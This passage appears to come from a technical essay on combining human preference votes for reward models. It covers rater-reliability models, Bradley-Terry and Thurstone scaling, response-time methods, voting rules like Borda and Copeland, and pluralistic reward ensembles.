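The model's accuracy estimates are unreliable when each rater has cast too few votes. If Ben and Cara share only 100 pairs, their agreement rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the 0.04 in the calculation could easily come out as −0.06 or 0.14, making Ana's estimated accuracy almost meaningless. With 10,000 shared pairs, the standard error falls to half a point. Panels of stronger raters need far fewer shared pairs because their agreement rates are further from 50 percent.

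Small samples also produce extreme estimates. Pullin and colleagues point out that EM often sets error rates to exactly 0 or 1, including in the 1979 paper. A rater with an estimated accuracy of 1 has an infinite log-odds weight and overrules everybody else. Their software therefore starts from a prior equivalent to about eight imaginary answers, 60 percent of them correct. A rater who was right on five items out of five then gets an estimated accuracy of about 0.75. The software also averages over many plausible sets of error rates instead of keeping only the best-fitting set. For the anaesthetists' data, this leaves the grades of five patients uncertain, with one split 60 to 40 between two grades, while the single best fit gives probabilities closer to 0 or 1. Another remedy is to share information between raters, either by assuming that their error rates are similar or, at the extreme,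 by giving everyone the same matrix.

The model can also swap the labels. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 produce the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, but with every right answer reversed, and collecting more votes doesn't help distinguish the two. Starting EM from the vote share usually leads to the version in which raters do better than chance, so the method again relies on Condorcet's assumption. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many raters always give the wrong answer, the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies". A few pairs with known answers can show which version is right.

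Known answers help even more when raters share a bias. Suppose Ben and Cara always pick the longer response, which is the better one in 60 percent of pairs, and Ana is right 90 percent of the time regardless of length. Ben and Cara agree on every pair, and each agrees with Ana on 58 percent. The model, with one accuracy per rater, gives the following estimates.

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
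|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Ben | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Cara | 0.60 | 1.00 |

These estimates fit the votes perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the problem, and more votes would only make the wrong figures more precise. Coding the pairs by length would expose Ben and Cara, because their votes would then all be identical, but this only works for a bias that somebody already suspects. Annotators also make the same errors without any such habit. Passonneau and Carpenter report that in a collection of news text that one of them helped to annotate, several annotators missed the same hard-to-spot names, which raised their agreement.

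### Adding the difficulty of each item

The basic model gives a rater the same error rates on easy and hard items. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, add difficulty in a model called GLAD (short for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties):

P(rater i is right on item j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢβⱼ)).

The ability αᵢ is zero for a rater who guesses and negative for a rater who tends to pick the wrong answer. βⱼ is always positive and shrinks towards zero as the item gets harder, so on the hardest items every rater has a 50 percent chance of being right. EM estimates the abilities, the difficulties and the right answers together.

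Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 people labelling 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Everybody was right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good labellers were right 95 percent of the time and weak ones 54 percent. Majority voting got 11.2 percent of the images wrong, the Dawid-Skene model 8.4 percent and GLAD 4.5 percent. (The paper gives the ratio of good to weak labellers as 25 to 1, but majority voting would then almost never fail, so the ratio must be the other way round, with about two good labellers in the fifty.)

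The Dawid-Skene model does badly here because it averages each labeller's accuracy over easy and hard images. Across all images, weak labellers are right 77 percent of the time and good ones 97.5 percent, so the model gives a good labeller's vote about three times the weight of a weak one's. On the hard images, where the weights matter, it should get about 18 times the weight.

In a test of GLAD, 20 crowd workers judged whether 160 photographs showed smiles of enjoyment, which involve a muscle around the eyes, or social smiles. GLAD's answers matched those of two certified experts on 78 percent of the photographs, while the majority vote matched them on 72 percent.

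GLAD can't represent misleading items, however, because βⱼ is positive, which makes a rater with positive ability always more likely to be right than wrong. With even prior odds, the log-odds for A are βⱼ multiplied by the difference between the total ability of A's supporters and that of B's. For given abilities, difficulty therefore affects how certain the result is but not which response wins. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds difficulty to the Dawid-Skene model, along with effects for guessing and for how sharply an item separates good raters from bad ones.

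### Bradley-Terry models with a reliability for each rater

The Dawid-Skene model treats every pair as a separate item and needs several votes on each. A Bradley-Terry model gives each chatbot a score, which links pairs that share a chatbot. If one rater compares chatbot X with Y and Y with Z, and another compares X with Z, their votes help estimate the same three scores even though they never judged the same pair. The model can therefore estimate raters' reliability with less overlap in the pairs they judge.

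Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, let the share of coin-flip votes differ between raters, with qᵣ as the probability that rater r really judges a pair:

P(r prefers A to B) = qᵣ × (Bradley-Terry probability) + (1 − qᵣ)/2.

EM now estimates the probability that each vote is a real judgement. For a rater with q = 0.8 who chooses a response that the current scores favour with a probability of 90 percent, this is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.10), or 0.88. If the current scores give the chosen response only a 10 percent chance, it falls to 0.44. The rater's new q is the average of these probabilities across their votes, adjusted by a prior. Aczel and colleagues tried the method on votes about compressed images, some of them from unscreened raters. On the unscreened votes, it correctly ranked the original reference image first, while an ordinary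 Bradley-Terry model and an older method that includes rater reliability did not.

Reliability can instead change how finely a judge distinguishes. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use

P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(s(A) − s(B)))),

with a discrimination γₖ for each judge. When the scores differ by 1, a judge with γ = 3.5 prefers the higher-scoring response 97 percent of the time, and a judge with γ = 0.05 only 51 percent. The coin-flip model caps a rater with q = 0.8 at 90 percent. Under the discrimination model, even a weak judge gets the most lopsided comparisons right. Xu and colleagues think this suits AI judges, which seldom vote perversely but differ in how well they detect small differences.

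Their simulations also show that when a model weights all judges equally despite these differences, its 95 percent confidence intervals contain the true scores less and less often as the number of comparisons grows, because the intervals shrink around biased estimates. On data from Chatbot Arena, the public site where people vote on chatbots, the rankings from ten AI judges had a correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from human votes when the model weighted the judges individually, and 0.970 when it weighted them equally. In a pool of six weak judges and two strong ones, individual weighting raised the rank correlation from 0.83 to 0.92. But that test compared rankings with the weighted model's own ranking from the full data, so part of the gain may reflect only the method's consistency with itself.

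A rater can have high discrimination, and so look reliable, but still be inaccurate. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) fit a similar model to eight AI judges. The estimated reliabilities had a correlation of 0.90 with how rarely a judge contradicted itself by preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, but only 0.72 with how well its rankings matched human scores. Weighting the judges only slightly improved the combined ranking of news summaries, raising its correlation with human scores from 0.494 to 0.505. A judge that always prefers the longer response would look extremely reliable, because ranking by length never produces a contradiction. Qian and colleagues conclude that, without known answers, no method of this kind can tell a consistently biased majority from a correct minority.

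The problem is worse for reward models, which have to score responses by their shared features. A developer would be judging raters by how well their votes follow general patterns, and raters with the most common habits would score best.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Asking raters to predict how others will vote, as well as to vote themselves, may reveal when a minority is correct. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that gets more votes than people predicted on average, called the surprisingly popular answer. The method works on a single question and needs no record of anyone's past votes.

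One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because the city is large and famous, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect many others to say yes. Both groups therefore predict a higher share of yes votes than there actually is, which makes the correct answer, "no," surprisingly popular.

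To see why the rule works, suppose the longer of two responses gets 80 percent of the votes when it is better and 60 percent when it is worse, so a majority favours it either way. Raters know both figures and initially consider the two cases equally likely. By Bayes' theorem, someone who votes for the longer response thinks it 57 percent likely to be better and predicts that it will get 71 percent of the votes. Someone who votes for the shorter response predicts that the longer one will get 67 percent. Every prediction is a weighted average of 80 and 60, so the longer response's actual share must be above the predictions when it is better and below them when it is worse.

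| Better response | Actual vote share of the longer response | Average prediction | Surprisingly popular response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 80% | 70.5% | Longer |
| Shorter | 60% | 69.5% | Shorter |

The vote share on its own would point to the longer response both times.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the rule on 490 items. Students answered questions about state capitals, and other participants answered general-knowledge questions. Dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and laypeople sorted artworks into price bands. The rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting, and 24.2 and 22.2 percent fewer than two methods that use people's stated confidence in their answers. These questions had answers the researchers could look up, and none involved comparing two chatbot responses.

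The rule depends on raters in the minority knowing that they are in the minority. In the length example, suppose the 40 percent who correctly choose the shorter response think its merits are obvious and predict that only 10 percent of people will prefer the longer one. The average prediction for the longer response then drops to about 47 percent. Since 60 percent actually choose it, it becomes surprisingly popular, and the rule picks the wrong response. The rule also needs a large panel, because the gap between votes and predictions is often small. If both responses are equally likely to be better and raters predict as in the table, applying the rule to five raters picks the better response about 70 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for a simple majority.

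## Why the vote share does not measure how much better a response is

Estimating each rater's reliability helps a developer decide which response is better, but not how much better it is. The size of the difference matters because reinforcement learning raises a language model's average score over many requests, so one large score difference can outweigh several small ones. A standard reward model derives the sizes of these differences from the vote shares.

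### From a share to a score difference

Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the score difference d gives

d = ln(v / (1 − v)),

where v is the vote share. A share of 50 percent gives a difference of 0, 75 percent gives 1.10 and 99 percent gives 4.60. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley-Terry training brings the predicted probabilities as close as it can to the observed preference frequencies, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. If some set of scores reproduces those frequencies exactly, training recovers it in the limit of unlimited data. The frequencies then settle every score difference between the responses that raters compared, and no other information about the responses plays any part.

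In an invented example, one user asks for a cover letter, and the two responses are identical except that one has a misspelt word. Nearly all raters notice, and 95 percent prefer the version without the error. Another user asks how much of a medicine to give a child, and the two responses are identical except that one gives ten times the correct dose. Few raters know the correct dose, so only 55 percent prefer the safe response. That is the share we would expect if one rater in ten spotted the error and the others split evenly.

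The formula gives a score difference of 2.94 for the typo and 0.20 for the wrong dose, so the typo counts about fifteen times as much in the reward model's scores. A change to the language model that removed one typo and introduced fourteen wrong doses would raise the total score.

Better raters would catch the wrong dose more often, but the problem would remain. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes a case in which almost everybody notices both an obvious spelling mistake and a piece of dangerous medical advice. Correcting either one wins close to 100 percent of the votes, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the two corrections equal importance.

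### Thurstone's model and the missing scale

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of comparisons that separates the size of a difference from how consistently people perceive it. Each response has an average quality μ, but a rater's impression of it varies around that average according to a normal distribution. A rater prefers whichever response makes the better impression, so

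P(a rater prefers A to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / σ).

Here σ, the noise, is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions, and Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below z. If the average gap and the noise are both 1, the share is Φ(1), or 84 percent. If both are 10, the share is still 84 percent. A Bradley-Terry model therefore assigns both pairs of responses the same score difference, 1.67.

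In Sun and colleagues' derivation, the Bradley-Terry model avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the differences between raters' biases have the same spread for every pair of responses. If this were true, the spread would only set the units of the scores. But raters' impressions of a typo hardly vary, while their impressions of a wrong dose range from "no difference" to "this could kill someone".

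A reward model could instead learn two numbers for each response, an average and a noise level. Fang and colleagues prove that votes alone cannot determine both, because multiplying all the averages and noise levels by the same positive number leaves every predicted vote share unchanged.

Multiplying everything by one number only changes the units, but raters usually compare responses to the same request, so each request can be rescaled separately. We could multiply the averages and noise levels for the medicine request by a thousand, leave those for the cover letter alone, and still predict the same votes. Training a neural network will produce some relative scale for the two requests, because the network uses the same parameters for both, but the votes are no evidence that this scale is right.

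### Two thresholds for each response

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with a second kind of label. Besides the comparisons, each response gets two yes-or-no labels, which record whether its quality exceeds a low bar τ₁ and whether it exceeds a high bar τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of a yes, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard normal curve that correspond to them, so that Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. The noise s and the average μ of that response are then

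s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s z₁.

For example, suppose the low bar is at 0 and the high bar is at 10. If a response clears the low bar 84 percent of the time and the high bar 16 percent of the time, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the average quality and the noise are both 5. If the probabilities are 98 and 2 percent, the average is still 5 but the noise is only about 2.5. The fixed distance between the bars supplies the unit that comparisons lack.

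Existing datasets rarely contain the labels this solution needs, so Fang and colleagues took scores from another reward model or from AI judges and set the bars at fixed percentiles of those scores. Any mistakes in the scores therefore carry over into the scale. The bars also have to mean the same thing for every request. An annotator who misses the wrong dose will put the response above both bars, and even one who catches the error can only put the response below the low bar, where a useless cover letter also goes.

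*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a similar remedy, labelling responses as good, normal or bad and training a reward model to predict a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. One motive is that a Bradley-Terry score shows only how a response compares with others, not whether it is acceptable.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

A developer can also ask raters how much better one response is. Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and collected answers for more than 25,000 pairs. They chose money because five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, whereas a rating of 5 out of 5 need not be five times as good as a rating of 1. They train their reward model so that the difference between the two responses' scores matches the stated amount.

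In one pair, the worse response to a question about data structures was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. Replacing it with a real answer was worth 6.34 on their scale, while replacing a chatty definition of "nuclear family" with a more formal one was worth 0.13. Raters might prefer the better response almost unanimously in both cases.

This method could reverse the result in the invented example. Suppose the one rater in ten who notices the wrong dose would pay $100 to correct it, and the other raters' offers average zero. The average offer is then $10. If every rater would pay 20 cents for the spelling they prefer, and 5 percent prefer the misspelt version, the average net offer to fix the typo is 18 cents. The dose counts for more than fifty times as much as the typo, even though 90 percent of raters missed it. Averaging offers assumes that different people's amounts are comparable,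 and raters won't pay to remove an error that none of them notices.

The raters reported that stating an amount took them 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing. On pairs held back from training, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with a squared error 56 percent lower than that of a model trained on choices. The comparison favours the first model because it was trained to predict amounts, but it does indicate that the amounts were more than noise. However, the raters did not have to pay the amounts they stated, and people may be careless with imaginary money.

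### What choices and response times can reveal

Without assumptions about the noise, a vote share doesn't even establish which response raters value more on average. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) starts from the known result that any observed choice frequencies are consistent with some pattern of noise under which the less popular option has the higher average value.

They illustrate this with a choice between one unit of money for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20 units. The chooser's attitude to risk varies, and the certain payment is chosen 60 percent of the time. When the chooser prefers the certain payment, its advantage is at most 0.83 on their utility scale, while the lottery's advantage can reach 2.31. The lottery's average utility is therefore about 0.05 higher, even though it is chosen less often. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) explain in *Time is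 Knowledge* that a choice frequency gives only the proportion of perceived differences that falls on each side of zero, not the average difference.

The time people take to choose can supply some of the missing information. In many experiments, people decide faster when they perceive a larger difference between the options. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this regularity to derive a test. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose A and 40 choose B. If B never leads at any time after the raters start, A's average value is at least as high as B's, because a minority with very strong preferences for B would have answered quickly and put B ahead early on. If B leads by 15 votes to 5 after ten seconds, the test is inconclusive.

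The test assumes that perceived differences of the same size lead to the same response time whichever option they favour, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the noise. Benkert and colleagues report that just over 60 percent of the choices in one earlier dataset passed the test.

Response times can also show which of two pairs has the larger gap, if the noise is symmetric around the average difference. When 80 percent of raters choose A, the other 20 percent perceive a difference below zero, so by symmetry another 20 percent perceive a difference of more than twice the average. These are the quickest quarter of A's supporters (20 out of 80), and the slowest of them perceives a difference of twice the average. If that person takes 8 seconds on one pair and the corresponding person takes 15 seconds on another, the first pair has the larger gap, provided that perceived differences and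 response times are related in the same way for both pairs. We would need to know the exact relationship to find out how much larger.

### Learning preference strength from response times

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, obtain actual sizes by assuming such a relationship. They use a drift-diffusion model, in which a rater's evidence wanders randomly but drifts towards the better response at a rate equal to the quality gap r. The rater chooses when the evidence reaches a limit of +a or −a. With a set to 1, the gap is

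r = (share for A − share for B) / average decision time.

| Quality gap r | Share for A | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

The time units are arbitrary. As the gap grows from 2 to 4, the vote share rises by less than two percentage points, which a panel of ten would rarely detect, but the decision time falls by almost half. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for reward models that are linear in a response's features, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are used, but polynomially when decision times are added. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) had already used the same diffusion model in a narrower setting, where an algorithm picks each question.

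If we ignore decision times, the diffusion model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model with a score difference of 2*ar*. A more cautious rater has a higher limit *a* and waits for more evidence before choosing. Doubling *a* doubles the score difference even though the responses haven't changed. At a gap of 1, this raises the vote share from 88 to 98 percent.

Response times work less well on text because annotators spend much of the time reading. *ResponseRank* tries to allow for this by comparing times only within groups of similar cases, such as comparisons by the same annotator. It then trains the reward model to give larger score differences to comparisons that were answered faster. With simulated response times, the method needed 61 to 83 percent as much data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Response times did not help on the human votes in MultiPref, possibly because the recorded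 time also included rating the strength of each preference and giving reasons.

When the same method treated agreement among MultiPref's four annotators as a sign of a strong preference, accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry model. Using the annotators' own descriptions of a preference as "slight" or "clear" raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. This is evidence that agreement carries information about strength, since large differences are often easy to see and so tend to attract large majorities. But the benchmark tests whether a reward model picks the right response, not whether its score differences are the right size. Some of the gain could also come from relying more on pairs whose labels are more likely to be correct.

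Neither agreement nor speed would help measure how much worse the wrong dose makes a response. Raters who don't notice the error have no reason to choose quickly, and a careful rater might spend several minutes checking the dose. In a response-time method, that delay would count as a sign that the two responses were almost equally good.

### Why posterior labels do not solve the problem

Posterior labels estimate the probability that response A is better, correcting for unreliable raters. But the score difference that fits such a label is the log odds that A is better. If the raters are independent and the prior odds are even, those odds depend only on the raters' competence and the vote margin, not on how much better one response is.

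With a competence of 0.65, a vote of 30 to 20 gives a score difference of 6.2, and a vote of 300 to 200 gives 62. The responses are the same in both cases, and the larger vote only gives us more evidence about which is better.

With enough evidence about the two explanations of why the sky is blue, the posterior label for A will be close to 1 whether A succeeds with 2 more children in a hundred than B or with 40 more. The gap between their scores after training then depends on factors such as the length of training.

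A developer who knew for certain that the clean cover letter and the correct dose were better would give both a label of 1. This improves on the vote shares, which made the typo fifteen times as important as the wrong dose, but it still treats the two errors as equally serious. To train on how much better one response is, the developer needs a target that measures it, such as the difference in success rates between the two explanations.

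### When a ranking is enough

Some uses of a reward model need only the order of the responses. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model has to rank responses correctly, and that any order-preserving transformation of the true scores is sufficient. This holds for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes several responses to one request and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If the response with the correct dose scores higher than the one with the wrong dose, it is selected whether the difference is 0.20 or 20.

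In reinforcement learning, the penalty for drifting from the original language model makes the size of the score difference, d, matter even within a single request. If the penalty has weight β, ideal training multiplies the original odds between two responses by e^(d/β). If the original model gives the correct dose half the time, training with β = 1 raises this to only 55 percent, the same as the vote share. With β = 0.1, it reaches 88 percent, so about one answer in eight still contains the wrong dose, while the typo has practically disappeared.

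The size of an improvement also matters when improving the response to one request worsens the response to another. Whitfill and Slocum give an example in which one language model corrects a medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, while a second makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons but is much worse overall. They prove that no training method that uses only which response won can always find the best available model, even if every label reflects a single, consistent set of preferences. Such trade-offs occur in practice. When they trained a model with DPO, the average loss on 100 held-out comparisons fell, but the loss on 27 of them rose.

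The same difficulty arises when a language model has to choose between a cautious answer and one that is usually excellent but occasionally disastrous. The right choice depends on how bad the disastrous answer would be, and ranking excellent first, cautious second and disastrous last doesn't measure that.

Even best-of-N selection can go wrong, because errors in the size of individual penalties can put responses in the wrong order when they differ in more than one way. For example, a reward model that has learned a penalty of 2.94 for a typo and 0.20 for a wrong dose may add the penalties together. It would then score a response with perfect spelling and ten times the correct dose 2.74 points higher than one with the correct dose and a misspelt word.

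## When the vote share is itself the right target

A misspelt word or a dose ten times too high is an error whether or not anyone notices it, but for many requests the choice between responses is a matter of taste. Suppose a user asks for a poem for a friend's sixtieth birthday, and 60 percent of people prefer a funny poem while 40 percent prefer a tender one. Neither group is mistaken, and no later test will prove one of them right. If the developer wants to know what people like, the right target is the population share of 60 percent, and the vote share is the natural estimate of it.

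Corrections designed for mistaken raters give misleading labels when raters differ in taste. If 60 raters always choose a funny poem over a tender one and 40 always choose the tender one, the Dawid-Skene model, starting from the vote shares, gives the first group an accuracy of 1 and the second an accuracy of 0. It then treats each vote for a tender poem as further evidence that the funny one is better, and the posterior label becomes 1. The majority label is also 1, so only the soft label of 0.6 records that 40% of raters prefer the tender poem. This argument applies only to the extent that disagreement is a matter of taste, which repeated annotation can help to show.

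### Extension, evidence and authority

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers should decide why a rater's judgement counts before deciding how to collect it or combine it with others.

Raters may simply apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to assess. A designer can then overrule a rater, and disagreement between them is noise. In that case, developers should choose raters who reproduce the designers' judgements and drop those who diverge too often. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and Coyne notes that they used 75 percent agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing contractors.

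Alternatively, raters may supply evidence that the developers lack. If the evidence concerns a fact, such as a safe dose, developers should choose raters for their expertise. Disagreement then means somebody is wrong, and Condorcet's reasoning can justify a majority label. If the evidence concerns what people want, the raters should represent those people. Coyne recommends keeping the percentage in this case, because the spread of opinion is what the developers are trying to estimate.

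Raters may also have authority, meaning their choices count because of who they are. Coyne compares such a panel to a small legislature, drawn at random from the public, whose decisions bind a developer who has agreed to follow them. The panel's members then need a fair way to settle disagreements. Majority rule is the usual method, but it may be unfair to a group that loses every vote.

The vote share is therefore the obvious target only when raters are evidence of what people want. Even matters of taste do not always call for it. Coyne favours the extension model for a chatbot's tone, arguing that a company has an interest in how its own product talks. Raters with authority should also decide whether a chatbot takes a stance on who won the 2020 US election, because although who won is a factual question, refusing to answer it is a political choice.

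A single vote can also combine answers to several of these questions. One rater may prefer an explanation of why the sky is blue because it is correct, and another because it is friendly. Coyne recommends collecting separate votes on separate qualities, each with its own raters and method of combining votes. The usual checks on agreement suit the extension model and questions of fact. But if a developer wants to learn the public's tastes, dismissing raters who disagree with their colleagues loses part of what the votes were meant to measure.

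### What a single reward model does with the shares

A single reward model trained on vote shares may not reproduce them. Suppose the birthday request could also be answered with a solemn poem. Sixty percent of people rank the poems, from best to worst, as funny, tender, solemn, and the other 40 percent rank them as tender, solemn, funny.

| Poem | Share against funny | Share against tender | Share against solemn | Average |
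|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funny | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Tender | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Solemn | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

No single set of scores fits this table. To match the first row, the funny poem's score must be 0.41 above each of the other two. The tender and solemn poems would then have equal scores, which predicts an even split between them, but everyone prefers the tender one. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best-fitting scores put the tender poem about 0.3 above the funny one. The reward model therefore predicts that 42 percent of people prefer funny to tender, when the true figure is 60 percent, and more data would not correct this error.

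The scores rank the responses in the same order as the last column of the table, the Borda count, as *Distributional Preference Learning* showed for pooled votes. Training settles when the t − p pushes on each response cancel, which happens when its average predicted share against the alternatives equals its average actual share. A higher score always means a higher average predicted share, so the response with the highest average actual share gets the highest score. The underlying equation is much older than reward models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

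Majority labels produce a different ranking. The funny poem wins both of its contests, so a reward model trained on the winners puts it first. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. In this example, the choice between soft and hard labels determines which poem the language model learns to write. The Borda count ranks the tender poem first, which is nobody's last choice. Critics of the Borda count object that it rewards bland answers over ones that many people love and others dislike.

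*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of user. One type strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Short and long summaries have the highest average value, but the medium summary has a slightly higher Borda count (50.3 percent against 49.8), so DPO favours the medium length, which no type strongly prefers.

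The Borda count also depends on which responses are in the dataset. If the dataset contained four nearly identical funny poems instead of one, a funny poem would average 54 percent and the tender one 52, so the ranking would flip even if people's tastes stayed the same. Language models often produce such near-copies. In data from Pew Research Center surveys, Shirali and colleagues found that changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top answer for 136 of them.

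Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. If the people who like the funny poem best pretend to prefer the solemn poem to the tender one, the tender poem's average drops from 70 to 40 percent and the funny poem wins. The vote share between the tender and solemn poems then misrepresents the raters' taste, since all of them prefer the tender poem to the solemn one.

Researchers have since tried to choose the voting rule deliberately. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents loss functions that approximate the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. A different rule changes how a single reward model ranks responses when annotators disagree, but one ranking still cannot represent both groups.

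Pooling can combine votes on different questions as well as votes from different people. *Distributional Preference Learning* used a dataset in which half the votes were on which response was more helpful and half on which was less harmful. It tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness votes scored the harmful answer higher in 4 percent of cases, one trained only on the helpfulness votes in 52 percent, and one trained on both in 25 percent.

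To detect such conflicts, they trained reward models to predict a range of scores instead of a single score for each response. Ranking responses by the low end of that range reduced the 25 percent to 13 percent. The model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68 to 66 percent. Here the disagreement came from the instructions, so the combined vote share did not measure anyone's taste.

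### Matching the shares with several reward functions

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* makes matching the shares the explicit goal. In place of one reward model, it uses an ensemble, a set of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. Each function counts as a vote for whichever response it scores higher, so it works like a voter with fixed tastes. Write p̂ for the total weight of the functions that score A above B, and p* for the population share that prefers A. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

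average of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ ε,

where the average covers requests and pairs of responses drawn from the starting language model.

Under this definition, a single function cannot match any divided pair, because its p̂ is always 0 or 1. For the three poems, two functions are enough to reproduce every share in the table. One has a weight of 0.6 and ranks the poems funny, tender, solemn. The other has a weight of 0.4 and ranks them tender, solemn, funny.

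The number of functions needed does not grow with the population. Suppose we draw k people at random and give each function one person's preferences. The ensemble's share is then the result of a poll of k people, with an expected squared error of p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Since this is the average over random draws, at least one set of k functions must have an error no larger than this. About 1/(4ε) functions are therefore enough for a squared error of ε. For ε = 0.01, a typical miss of 10 percentage points, 25 functions are enough.

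This proof shows that a good ensemble exists, but developers can't use it to build one because they never see anyone's complete preferences. Finding a perfect match is hard even with a single request, m possible responses and known population shares. A perfect match never needs more than m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions, or 46 for ten responses. But the researchers prove that finding them is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. An efficient method would also determine whether a given table of shares could come from some population with consistent rankings, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

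In practice, the researchers settle for an approximate match and add reward models one at a time. The first model trains on the vote shares and each later one trains on the errors that remain. The researchers recompute the weights after each addition. They fitted eight models to each of four datasets, three with human raters and one with simulated raters. Ensembles of two to four models had a lower squared error on new requests than any single reward function could achieve, and the gains tapered off at about six models.

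That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds. On a pair with a 60–40 split, a function that sides with the majority has a squared error of 0.16, while a constant guess of 50 percent has an error of 0.01. Across a dataset, the constant guess beats the best single function whenever the average majority is below 75 percent. The average was 63 percent in MultiPref and 74 percent in HelpSteer2, another dataset with human raters. On both, two equally weighted functions that always gave opposite answers would amount to a constant guess of 50 percent and beat the benchmark without having learned anything. The other two datasets, with averages of 76 and 84 percent, provide better evidence that the ensembles learned something about the raters.

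Matching the shares does not necessarily give people what they want, either. If a system picks a reward function at random in proportion to its weight, 60 percent of users get a funny poem, regardless of which kind they prefer. The chance that a user gets the preferred kind is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent, compared with 60 percent if everyone gets the funny poem. Random selection does preserve variety, which the researchers value for creative work. They also suggest showing several answers or letting users choose a version, either of which could satisfy both groups.

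Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, pursue a similar aim with one language model. The model first predicts an opinion, with probabilities that match how common each opinion is in the group, and then writes an answer that expresses it. When they trained small models on conflicting preferences with ordinary DPO, the models increasingly favoured the answers the minority had rejected.

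### Small panels and unrepresentative ones

A developer who wants the population share usually has only a rough estimate of it. The standard error of a vote share from n independent raters is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the population share. For an evenly divided population, this is 0.25 with four raters, 0.16 with ten and 0.05 with a hundred. Four raters from such a population will split three to one or four to zero in 10 cases out of 16, and the developer may then wrongly conclude that most people prefer one of the responses.

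This noise also affects tests of an ensemble. If the population is evenly divided on every pair, an ensemble that matches it perfectly will still appear to have a squared error of 0.0625 when the developer checks it against four raters' votes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proves that sampling noise adds the same amount to every ensemble's expected error, so the noise does not change which ensemble is best.

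Pooling votes across similar pairs reduces noise, so soft labels from small panels can still be useful in large numbers. But the pooled share is informative about a particular pair only if people's tastes are similar across all the pairs.

Collecting more votes does not correct for an unrepresentative panel. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are under 40, and 80 percent of them prefer the funny poem, compared with 40 percent of older users. The population share is 60 percent, but if nine in ten raters are under 40, the vote share will approach 76 percent as the panel grows. A developer who recorded the raters' ages could reweight the age groups, but reweighting only corrects for differences that were recorded. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that people with a stake in a system are typically not the ones who label its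 data. Screening raters for agreement with the designers can make the panel even less representative.

### When the minority cares more

Even a census of preferences would not record how much each person cares. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to university. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but poorer students may need that information to work out how to pay for university.

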